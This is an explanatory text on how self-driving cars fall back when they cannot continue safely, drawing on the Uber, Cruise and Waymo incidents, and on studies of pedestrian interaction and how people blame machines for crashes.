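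Braking at the last moment would have greatly reduced the impact speed. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. If its brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed it at 0.92 *g*, which Tempe police judged it capable of on that road, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* gives a similar estimate of 24 mph, based on preliminary timings.

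Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, since a test car that keeps braking hard for nothing will eventually cause a crash behind it. But the company reduced false alarms by accepting more missed hazards, and relied on the operator to catch them, which could work only if she was watching the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one.

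### Stopping as a fallback

A self-driving car that can't continue safely needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a person behind the wheel. It has four main options.

| Fallback | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Sensors that still work at shorter range | Faster traffic runs into the back |
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes and some idea of what is behind | The car blocks traffic and emergency vehicles |
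| Pull over | A clear view of the kerb and of anyone near the car | The car hits someone on the way |
| Ask for remote help | A working network and a free agent | The car waits in the road for an answer |

Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place than stopping in the lane, but it requires more sensing. A car that has lost its right-hand lidar and cameras may be unable to leave the road safely, even if there is good reason to.

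The aim of a fallback is to reach what standards call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's taxonomy defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. From Level 4 upwards, the automated system must reach it without human help. The standard doesn't specify where the car should stop. Stopping in the current lane can qualify, as can leaving traffic or returning to a depot.

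UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, is more specific. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds, then switch on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Germany's 2021 law instead sets a goal, requiring the car to put itself in a state that gives other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety, with due regard to the traffic. This goal covers more situations than the UN procedure, but it is much harder for engineers to test whether a car meets it.

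All these rules are sensible when the car has assessed its situation correctly. But the car can only estimate "minimal risk" from its own information, and it usually needs a fallback because something is wrong with that information.

### San Francisco, October 2023

After a collision, robotaxis run by Cruise, a company then owned by General Motors, would either stay where they were or pull over out of traffic. According to the recall document filed with NHTSA, the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision appeared to be.

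On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, a distance Cruise confirmed in a statement. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to three errors, according to Carrier Management (2024). The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It treated a frontal collision as a side impact, for which its rules favoured clearing the road. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. According to Reuters, it concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

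Pulling over is a good response to a scraped door, because a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The car followed a rule its engineers had specified in advance. The rule did harm because the car applied it to the wrong kind of collision, a mistake a bystander could have corrected immediately.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). Staying still is clearly right when a person is under the car. Whether the change would work in other cases depended on how broad a range of situations the software classified as similar.

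### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's cars had trouble on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may proceed and waits at the junction for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

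They worked again for the first few hours, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the day. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than the agents could answer them, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers retrieved the car in the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

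*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move another Waymo before more crews could get in. City dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's emergency-services hotline, much of it on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city found 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It admits that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

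Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, 10 requests arrive each minute and cars rarely have to wait. If a power cut raises this to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 5 minutes to reach an agent. These numbers are invented because, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

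Each car's decision to wait was defensible. Other drivers can go round one car stopped at a junction, but several stopped cars may block the junction. The harm of a stop therefore depends on how many other cars are stopping nearby, which a calculation that considers one car at a time leaves out. Koopman made the same point after the power cut, observing in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that a fleet has a problem if thousands of robotaxis stop and ask for help at once.

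Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. These changes should help in the next power cut, but may do less in an earthquake that also damages the phone network the cars use to receive these updates. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. San Francisco wants companies to draw up emergency plans and test them with the city. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

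### Slowing down as confidence falls

No single fallback would have worked for both Cruise's car, which moved when it should have stayed still, and the many Waymo cars that failed to move. An alternative is for a car to slow down as its confidence falls, instead of driving normally until its confidence drops below a threshold.

This works well when the car knows how far it can see. It should be able to stop within that distance, *R*. If it takes time *t* to react and then slows at a rate *a*, its speed *v* must satisfy

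*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *R*.

On a slippery wet road, a car that brakes at 0.4 *g* after a reaction time of half a second, and whose sensors reach 100 m ahead, can travel at up to 94 km/h and still stop within that distance. If fog cuts the range to 50 m, the limit falls to 65 km/h, and at 20 m it falls to 39 km/h. Regulation 157 already lists reducing speed among the ways a system can compensate for poor visibility.

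Slowing down could also have helped in Tempe, where the difficulty was interpreting what the sensors detected. From 3.8 seconds before the impact, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. It could have been designed to slow the car in response, even without identifying her as a pedestrian. Had it braked at 0.2 *g*, roughly as a driver does when approaching a red light, the car would have reached the point of impact at about 24 mph instead of 39, and almost a second later. In that extra time, she would have walked another metre or so. Hard braking at the end could then have stopped the car.

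False positives would still occur, but each would do less harm. Slowing for a plastic bag wastes a few seconds, while an emergency stop may cause a crash. Even so, a car that slows for every doubtful object would be tiresome to ride in and to follow, and its maker would be tempted to raise the threshold again. Slowing can also be dangerous on a fast road. If a self-driving car slows to 39 km/h in fog, a human driver behind it still doing 80 may not see it in time. The self-driving car might do better to leave the road at the next exit while it still can.

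Linking a car's speed to its software's confidence also requires that confidence to fall when it should. In the Tesla crashes, the software often failed to detect poor visibility, so such a rule would have had little effect. Makers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of sensor and by checking that the software's stated confidence is accurate in both fog and sunshine. Slowing down was not enough in the power cut, when Waymo's cars had already come to a stop. They needed a safe way to start again without waiting for an agent, such as edging forward and giving way to anyone who moved first.

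Slowing down would have done little for the woman in San Francisco, because a car can drag someone at walking pace. The car needed to consider the consequences of misjudging the collision. Suppose that pulling over with a person underneath causes 100 units of harm, and that staying stopped in the lane causes 0.5 units by blocking traffic. Staying is then better whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.5%. The chance is surely higher than that if a pedestrian was in front of the car a moment ago, the car has just hit something, and it can't locate her now. In that case, the car should stay still until it can determine where she is.

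Even this rule needs exceptions, for instance when the car has stopped on a railway crossing or is on fire. A remote agent looking through the cameras could recognise many of these situations, if one were free within seconds.

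## Can the people around a self-driving car predict it?

A self-driving car gains time by slowing down when its software's confidence is low, but this can confuse people nearby, who can't see why it is slowing. A pedestrian may think the car is yielding to her, while the driver behind may not expect it to slow.

Harry Surden, a law professor, and Mary-Anne Williams, a robotics researcher, argue in *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that people avoid a great deal of harm on the road by predicting one another's movements. People do this using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, partly by imagining oneself in their place. When a car slows near a crosswalk, a waiting pedestrian assumes that the driver has seen her and is letting her cross. But a self-driving car may be slowing for a reason she can't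 see, perhaps an object farther up the road, and may not have detected her. Her normally reliable assumption could then lead her to step in front of the car.

Surden and Williams call the underlying problem technological opacity. A system is opaque if ordinary people can't tell from the outside what it is doing or will do next, even when it is working properly. We have little trouble predicting lifts, which computers control, because they only go up and down. We also have little trouble predicting ordinary cars, which can go almost anywhere, because people drive them. A self-driving car is harder to predict because it can go almost anywhere and a computer controls it.

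Under one proposal, cars would signal both that they have detected someone and what they intend to do. Makers would also standardise how their cars behave, so that what a pedestrian learns from one company's cars applies to another's, and the law would push them to do so. Without legal pressure, a company has little reason to adopt a competitor's signals.

Human drivers can mislead pedestrians in the same way, for example by slowing down to look for a house number. But pedestrians can often check what a driver is doing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, describes how people do this near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They step partly off the kerb and make sure a car is slowing before they cross. They often look at the driver too, and sometimes wave through one who has been waiting patiently to turn. A self-driving car that can't recognise the wave may stay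 where it is, and people may stop being courteous to it.

### Do other drivers hit them more often?

If self-driving cars often surprised the drivers behind them, those drivers should run into them more often. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this. Other vehicles ran into the back of a driverless Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes serious enough to count, or 0.26 per million miles. That was 40% lower than the rate of 0.43 for human-driven cars in the same areas. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's cars may also have spent more of their time on slow streets, which could account for some of the difference. The data make a large increase unlikely, but they don't establish that Waymos are hit less often.

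These crashes still made up 20% of Waymo's total, compared with 11% for human drivers, because Waymo's rates for most other kinds of crash were even further below those of human drivers. Readers of the crash reports will notice how often people run into Waymos and may wrongly conclude that the cars are unusually likely to be hit.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a driverless Waymo from behind.

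| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

There is no matching count for human drivers, so the table can't show whether 48 is a lot. But in half of these crashes, the Waymo stopped for a sign or a light that the driver behind could also see. Opacity is a more plausible cause when the Waymo was moving or yielding, since the car can block the following driver's view of the pedestrian it is yielding to. A couple of the 48 crashes may have followed phantom braking. In one, Waymo reported that its car had stopped after detecting "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed.

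Stopping in an unexpected place can cause other kinds of crash. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it safely. A fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The SUV's driver needed to know that there might be a stationary car at the end of the ramp, and knowing about the routing error would not have helped. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested to Understanding AI that one could ask "would a taxi stop here?" as well as whether a stop was lawful. His question is a good test of whether other drivers can predict a stop, because they have spent years learning where taxis stop.

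### Signs and lights on the outside

In 2018 the start-up Drive.ai put screens on the outside of its self-driving vans in Frisco, Texas. A van stopped at a crosswalk might display "Waiting for you to cross", according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Uber had filed patents for flashing signs and for holograms projected onto the road ahead.

Experiments suggest such signals help a little. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, put 28 people on a virtual street and asked them to hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The approaching cars had either no signal or one of four designs: brake lights on the front, a moving strip of light, a smiling face, or the word "WALK". When a car was yielding, all four designs made people feel safe more of the time. When a car wasn't yielding, the signals made no difference. People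 understood the word immediately but had to learn the other designs.

On a real street, a car can display "WALK" for a woman at the kerb, but a boy farther along may read it too, and the car can't control whether the van in the next lane stops. People may also come to trust the display more than the car's movement. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), a simulator study with 60 participants, the signal sometimes came on when the car was not going to yield, and some participants stepped into the road.

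Pedestrians may not need signals from the car much. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings tested displays on the front of a van in 2017 and found that most people still decided when to cross by judging the gap, much as they would with an ordinary vehicle. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume, and the car passed 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing nobody at the wheel, yet dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

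So the most useful signal may be the car's own movement, such as early, gentle braking. This doesn't fully answer Surden and Williams, because a car that slows near a crosswalk for some other reason still looks as if it is yielding. One fix would be to program the car to be ready to stop whenever it slows near someone waiting there, since that person may take the slowing as a signal to cross.

### Should bystanders learn to predict the cars?

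Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with ties to Drive.ai, wanted the public to help by adapting to self-driving cars. He told the Los Angeles Times that people have always adapted to new kinds of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains and to drive carefully around school buses because children may run out. He asked people near self-driving cars to "please be lawful and please be considerate".

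Brooks was appalled, and replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that the cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, but Ng now seemed to be promising this only if everybody else changed their behavior. If governments could get people to behave just by asking, he wrote, they could ask them not to drive drunk and save thousands of lives immediately. He also noted that driverless trains usually have glass walls along the platform, so nobody has to rely on passengers staying off the tracks.

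Ng's own version of the plan is more reasonable than the one Brooks attacked. In *Self-driving cars are here*, Ng wrote that companies are responsible for safety and asked them to paint their cars a distinctive colour, fit exterior screens and run education programmes with local governments. He also admitted that no company's cars could reliably interpret a construction worker's hand gestures. Much of this is close to what Surden and Williams had recommended two years earlier.

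People will learn how self-driving cars behave even if no one teaches them. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. Residents can learn this only because Roman drivers behave much the same from week to week, but a software update can change how a whole fleet of self-driving cars behaves overnight. Different companies' cars may also behave differently.

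The school bus is a poor example for Ng, because licensed adults have learned to be careful around it to protect children who haven't. His request would put more of the burden on pedestrians, some of whom are young children. Shifting the burden this way also has a precedent. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because carmakers lobbied for it in the 1920s, largely to head off speed limits and other regulations. Education may well prevent some crashes, but a carmaker shouldn't count on it when deciding how fast its cars may pass a school.

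### The game of chicken

Pedestrians who can predict a car can also take advantage of it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. For both the pedestrian and the car, going first is better than waiting, and waiting is much better than colliding. The table below uses invented numbers, with the pedestrian's payoff first and the car's second.

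| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | −1,000, −100 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or she waits and the car keeps going. In both, neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If *q* is the probability that the car fails to stop, crossing is worth

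(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*q*,

and waiting is worth 0. She should therefore cross only if *q* is below about 0.1%. If one human driver in a hundred is drunk or looking at a phone, she should wait, and Millard-Ball says that pedestrians usually do so even when they have the right of way. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 10,000 times, she should cross. He imagines a city in 2050 where people walk into the road whenever they like and traffic barely moves.

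In 2018 Waymo routinely met pedestrians who stepped in front of its cars, moved away and stepped out again as a prank, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such behavior is less likely to cause gridlock while most cars still have human drivers, because a pedestrian who walks out in front of a robotaxi may also face a human driver in the next lane.

The usual proposals for restoring the balance are fences and fines. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who can either ride across a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car or wait. Without a fine, riding across is worth 20 to the cyclist if the car stops. When Michieli and Badia add a fine of 15, the only stable outcome is for the cyclist to wait and the car to go. However, this result depends on their also raising the value of waiting to 15.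 The fine alone isn't enough because it cuts the value of riding across to 5, which is still more than the 3 that the original model gave for waiting while the car also stops.

Another proposal is to make the car yield slightly less readily. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a small self-driving vehicle that chose at random between full and half speed as a pedestrian approached its path. The vehicle's chance of slowing rose as the two got closer, but it was never certain to yield. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time.

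The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second and carried an operator who could cut the power, so the participants had little to fear. The model fitted their behaviour best if they valued avoiding a collision at just three seconds of their time. Soni and Fox suggest that people were also avoiding the discomfort of getting too close. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard, as one would expect from Millard-Ball's argument.

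A car that sometimes refuses to yield would be hard to defend after it hit someone. With the numbers in the table, the car benefits from keeping going only if the chance that the pedestrian steps out is below about 1%. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes a similar point with a father and daughter at the roadside. The car does best by maintaining its speed if they wait, but even a small chance that they cross can make this a bad choice. Inching forward, as human drivers do, seems a better way to claim a turn, as long as the car always stops for anyone who doesn't give way.

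### Would people exploit a published crash rule?

Millard-Ball adds that pedestrians can safely cross in front of a self-driving car only if it has enough room to brake. In an unavoidable crash it doesn't, so someone who steps out within its stopping distance can't count on it to yield.

If a company announced that its cars would brake as hard as they could and stay in their lane, a pedestrian would gain nothing by forcing a crash, because the car would hit her. A prankster could still make the car brake hard, and the vehicle behind might run into it, but that is already possible with any car that stops for people.

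A published rule that cars swerve to save the greater number would be easier to abuse. A group who ran into the road would know that the car might turn away from them and towards one person on the pavement, whom Lawlor's idea of a safe space is meant to protect. Few people would risk their lives by trusting a car's software just to save a few seconds, so the greater worry is that somebody who wants to hurt the person on the pavement could use the rule to make a car swerve at him.

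Keeping the rule secret wouldn't be much protection, since employees would know it and a video of one crash might reveal it. Secrecy would also prevent the public from objecting before anyone was hurt. People who cross in front of these cars every day can learn how they yield, but not what they do in an unavoidable crash. Even if a company published its rule, hardly anyone would remember it in the second before an impact. People would act on what they expect a car to do, and most would probably expect it to brake and keep going straight.

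## Do people judge crashes by their kind as well as their number?

A pedestrian who misjudges what a self-driving car will do learns of the error within a second or two. But most people have never crossed the road in front of one, and they learn about the cars' mistakes from the news. If the news describes mistakes that no sober driver would make, a low crash rate may not reassure them much.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about artificial intelligence at Stanford, predicted in a 2018 Wall Street Journal essay, *Why We Find Self-Driving Cars So Scary*, that even if self-driving cars are safer overall, the public will accept them only when they fail in "predictable and reasonable ways". He was replying to Elon Musk, who had complained that newspapers ignore over a million road deaths a year and report every crash of an automated car. Kaplan agreed that the cars could greatly reduce deaths, but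 thought Musk had misunderstood how people perceive risk.

The full essay, reprinted by AutoRacing1 as *Why autonomous cars are downright scary*, begins with mistakes that human drivers also make, such as misjudging a bend in heavy rain or changing lanes without noticing a motorcycle. Kaplan expects people to forgive a car for these, because they might have done the same. He then imagines a car that runs off the road in broad daylight because it mistakes a glint on its camera lens for the headlights of an oncoming truck, and one that brakes hard on a highway because an approaching rainstorm briefly looks like a concrete wall. He doubts that people would buy such a car, however rarely it did these things. He gives no survey or experiment to support this.

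Kaplan's phrase combines two ideas. A reasonable mistake is one that a careful human might make, and a predictable mistake is one that people can anticipate. For instance, a car that brakes for every shadow makes predictable mistakes, but not reasonable ones.

His claim can also be read as weak or strong. The weak version is that people react worse to a strange mistake than to an ordinary one that does the same harm. If this reaction is specific to self-driving cars, and not just to bad driving, the difference should be larger when a machine is driving. The strong version, suggested by the word "only", is that people would choose a more dangerous fleet that fails in ordinary ways over a safer one that fails strangely. Nearly all the research bears on the weak version.

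### Mistakes in easy and difficult situations

People blame drivers more for some mistakes than for others. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six short stories in which a driver made a mistake and crashed. Some participants read about a human driver and others about a machine. Some situations were simple, meaning that most people handle them without trouble, and others were complex, meaning that they demand more skill. A second study, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, which are unusual and require some improvisation, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

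In the second study, participants gave an average of about 73 points of blame out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in a novel one and 47 in a complex one. They blamed both humans and machines most in simple situations. Overall, participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, although in the second study the comparison was inconclusive for simple situations.

The drop from 73 to 47 supports Kaplan because it shows that people don't treat all crashes alike. It also seems much larger than the gap between machines and humans, which the researchers admit may look small on a 100-point scale.

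Other parts of the results fit Kaplan's claim less well. Participants also had less sympathy for human drivers who made mistakes in simple situations, presumably because such mistakes suggest carelessness whoever makes them. In complex situations, where a good driver might well have crashed too, participants still blamed the machine more, although he expects people to forgive these mistakes. If people were especially upset by a machine failing at something any driver can do, the gap between machine and human should have been widest in simple situations. But in the second study, those were the only situations where it was unclear whether there was a gap at all.

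Participants also rated the same situations as harder for a machine than for a human, and after reading the stories they said they had expected a mistake slightly more from the machine. So people did not excuse the machine for making mistakes they thought it might make. This evidence is weak, because reading five stories about crashes could have changed what people said they expected, and expectations explained only about 1% of the variation in blame.

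None of the stories included an error as odd as mistaking a rainstorm for a wall. Franklin and colleagues varied the situation and the driver but not the cause of the error, and Kaplan's examples depend on that cause. Running a red light on an empty street is a failure in a simple situation whatever the cause, but people might react differently to a dirty lens than to software that mistook the light for a balloon.

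### What people expect machines to be good at

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, object that difficulty is too crude a measure. A situation can be difficult because it is sudden, dark, crowded or unfamiliar, and people may expect a computer to handle some of these difficulties better than others.

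In one study, 206 people in Britain considered six incidents, including a child running out from between parked cars, a deer jumping into the road and a falling tree. Each incident had three versions, which ended in a near miss, a collision without injuries or a collision with injuries. Half the participants read that an experienced human was driving and half that a computer was, in both cases with an "impeccable safety record". In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the computer more than the human, but only when there was a collision.

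The exception was an incident in which a car went round a stopped bus as pedestrians walked out from in front of the bus, and people blamed the human driver more. In *The Blame Game*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that people expect computers to react faster, but expect humans to be better at realising that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road. The bus incident reduced the average difference in blame between computer and human, so the difference across all six incidents fell just short of statistical significance.

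The group proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so they tested it in a second experiment with 200 new participants. Each scenario had one version with a strong warning and one with a weak warning. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. In another pair, the pedestrians appeared from in front of either a bus or a lorry. Participants blamed the computer more when the warning was weak and the human more when it was strong. The reversal was in the predicted direction but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in blame.

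Hitting somebody who steps backwards into the road without warning is a reasonable mistake by Kaplan's standard, because even a careful driver may do it. Yet participants blamed the computer more than the human for it. They blamed the computer less than the human for failing to allow for passengers near a stopped bus, a mistake that an experienced driver should avoid. They seem to have judged the computer by what they think computers do well, rather than by whether a human might have made the same mistake. If so, making self-driving cars fail more like humans might not make people more forgiving.

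The crash in Santa Monica combined both kinds of situation, because the girl appeared suddenly but the school drop-off was a strong warning that a child might run out. Zhang's results suggest that the public may be more willing to excuse the car for missing that warning than for reacting too slowly. But people answered the first set of questions in 2021 or earlier, when few of them had seen a driverless taxi. They may expect more, and so be less lenient, now that companies advertise software that interprets whole scenes.

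### Does the choice matter more than the result?

If people care how a car fails, their judgement of it should depend heavily on the action it took. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 129, 152 and 171 people in Britain. All three experiments used the same nine situations, including a pedestrian stepping into the road, an ambulance stuck behind the car, a bin blown into its path and a slow cyclist.

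In one experiment the car dealt with the problem by crossing a broken white line, which is legal in Britain if it is safe. In another it crossed double solid lines, which is illegal. In the third it stayed behind the solid lines and braked or waited. The stories about crossing a line ended in either a collision with minor injuries or a near miss, depending on something the car couldn't control, such as a vehicle reversing out of a driveway. This table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 to 10, with human drivers and computers combined.

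| What the car did | Blame after a good ending | Blame after a bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Crossed double solid lines | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Stayed in its lane | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The outcome affected blame more than the type of driver did. When the car crossed solid lines, a collision added 2.6 points of blame compared with a near miss, while a computer driver added 0.7 compared with a human. When the car crossed a broken line, participants blamed the computer more than the human only in emergencies. They also blamed the computer more when it obeyed the law by staying in its lane. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because some of its bad outcomes were only traffic jams.

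Zhang and colleagues also asked the participants who read about computers how likely they would be to use a self-driving car, before and after the stories. People became less willing after reading about illegal manoeuvres that ended in collisions, but not after the same manoeuvres ended in near misses. When the car stayed in its lane, their willingness rose after good endings and fell after bad ones. They were largely responding to luck, which is evidence against the idea that a carmaker can win acceptance by choosing the right rule for its cars.

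This is stronger evidence that people care about harm than that they are indifferent to strange behaviour. All the manoeuvres were sensible responses to a real problem, and none of the cars reacted to a hazard that wasn't there. Crossing a line to let an ambulance through is unusual for a computer, but the reason is easy to understand.

The experiments suggest why a single strange crash might matter so much. Participants' trust in the computer in a story depended strongly on how much they already trusted self-driving cars in general. Trust in a human driver was more closely tied to how much they blamed that driver. The researchers think people see self-driving cars as all alike, and expect a computer that has made a mistake to repeat it. People have good reason to think so, since one company's cars usually run the same software. A car that veers away from a glint on its lens may have a fault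 that thousands of others share, whereas a tired driver who veers off the road doesn't make other drivers any more likely to do the same.

### When a human shares the driving

Most of these experiments found that people blame machines more, but *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, found a case where people blame machines less. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. One drove, and the other monitored and could override. In some stories, only one made a mistake, by swerving unnecessarily into the pedestrian. Participants then put most of the blame on whichever had made the mistake, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

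In other stories, the main driver headed towards the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Both made a mistake, but participants blamed the human more. They also blamed the machine less when there was a human to blame too, although its mistake was no more reasonable. In the second study, 382 people rated the machine's blame and responsibility at 76 out of 100 when it was the only driver, 60 when it drove with a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup.

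The direction of the gap between human and machine is better established than its size. The gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but under 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 people.

The findings are compatible because Franklin and Zhang compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. Shared control resembles driving a car with driver assistance. In a robotaxi, blame that might have gone to an inattentive driver falls on the machine and its maker. A company that removes the driver may face more blame for the same software error, even if the error is no stranger.

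### Automation that fails at easy tasks

Some of the best support for Kaplan comes from research on automation outside driving. In an experiment published in 2006, Madhavan and colleagues had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. Some aids made mistakes only on difficult targets, while others also missed easy ones. People who saw an aid fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often, even on difficult targets, where its advice could have helped them.

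People may assume that a machine that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones. That works for humans, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at algebra, but it can be wrong for software. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes experiments with mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do better on the problems that people find easier, even after seeing many of its results.

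The same work includes a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those that were less reasonable, meaning further from what a human would have said, made people trust the chatbot less and stop using it sooner. This is close to what Kaplan predicted, because the answers differed only in how strange they seemed. But people who share the road with a self-driving car can't opt out the way a parent can stop using a chatbot.

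Ratings of software that detects people near railway tracks show how much an implausible mistake lowers people's opinion of it, compared with any mistake at all. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 participants image sequences in which a simulated detector had highlighted the people it found, then asked them to rate its performance from 0 to 100.

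| What the detector did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95 |
| Missed people who were hard to see or recognise | 66 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 54 |

People did penalise the detector for missing somebody obvious, but only by 12 points more than the 29 they took off for any miss. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the average rating was about 70. A possible reason, described in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, is that people expect automation to be perfect and so tend to underestimate it once it makes mistakes.

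Where the missed person was standing mattered even more. The detector's average rating was 36 when it overlooked a hard-to-see person on the track close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and off the track. Müller had told participants that the detector could not judge danger and only had to find people, but they still rated it lower when the person it missed was in more danger. This fits what Zhang found about collisions and near misses. It also fits *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), in which people tried to recognise images with an automated aid. When the aid failed, their trust fell more if they then got the answer wrong, but only marginally more if they could have done the task unaided.

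### An experiment that varied both

These experiments don't show whether people would accept strange errors if there were fewer of them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied both the number and kind of errors in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, but they studied software that draws diagrams. Their 577 American participants watched the software attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the easiest diagrams for half of the participants and on the hardest for the other half.

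Participants then offered money for the chance to use the software on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average offer was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen the software fail on easy diagrams offered 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

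This is the most direct evidence against Kaplan, but it is not strong. The results are also compatible with a true difference of about three cents, and two additional errors lowered offers by only two or three cents. The experiment therefore can't rule out that failing on easy diagrams puts people off as much as making two more errors. Easy errors also lowered people's opinion of how useful AI would be to them, by a small but statistically significant amount. And people could lose less than 50 cents on a diagram, so the experiment is a poor model of a crash.

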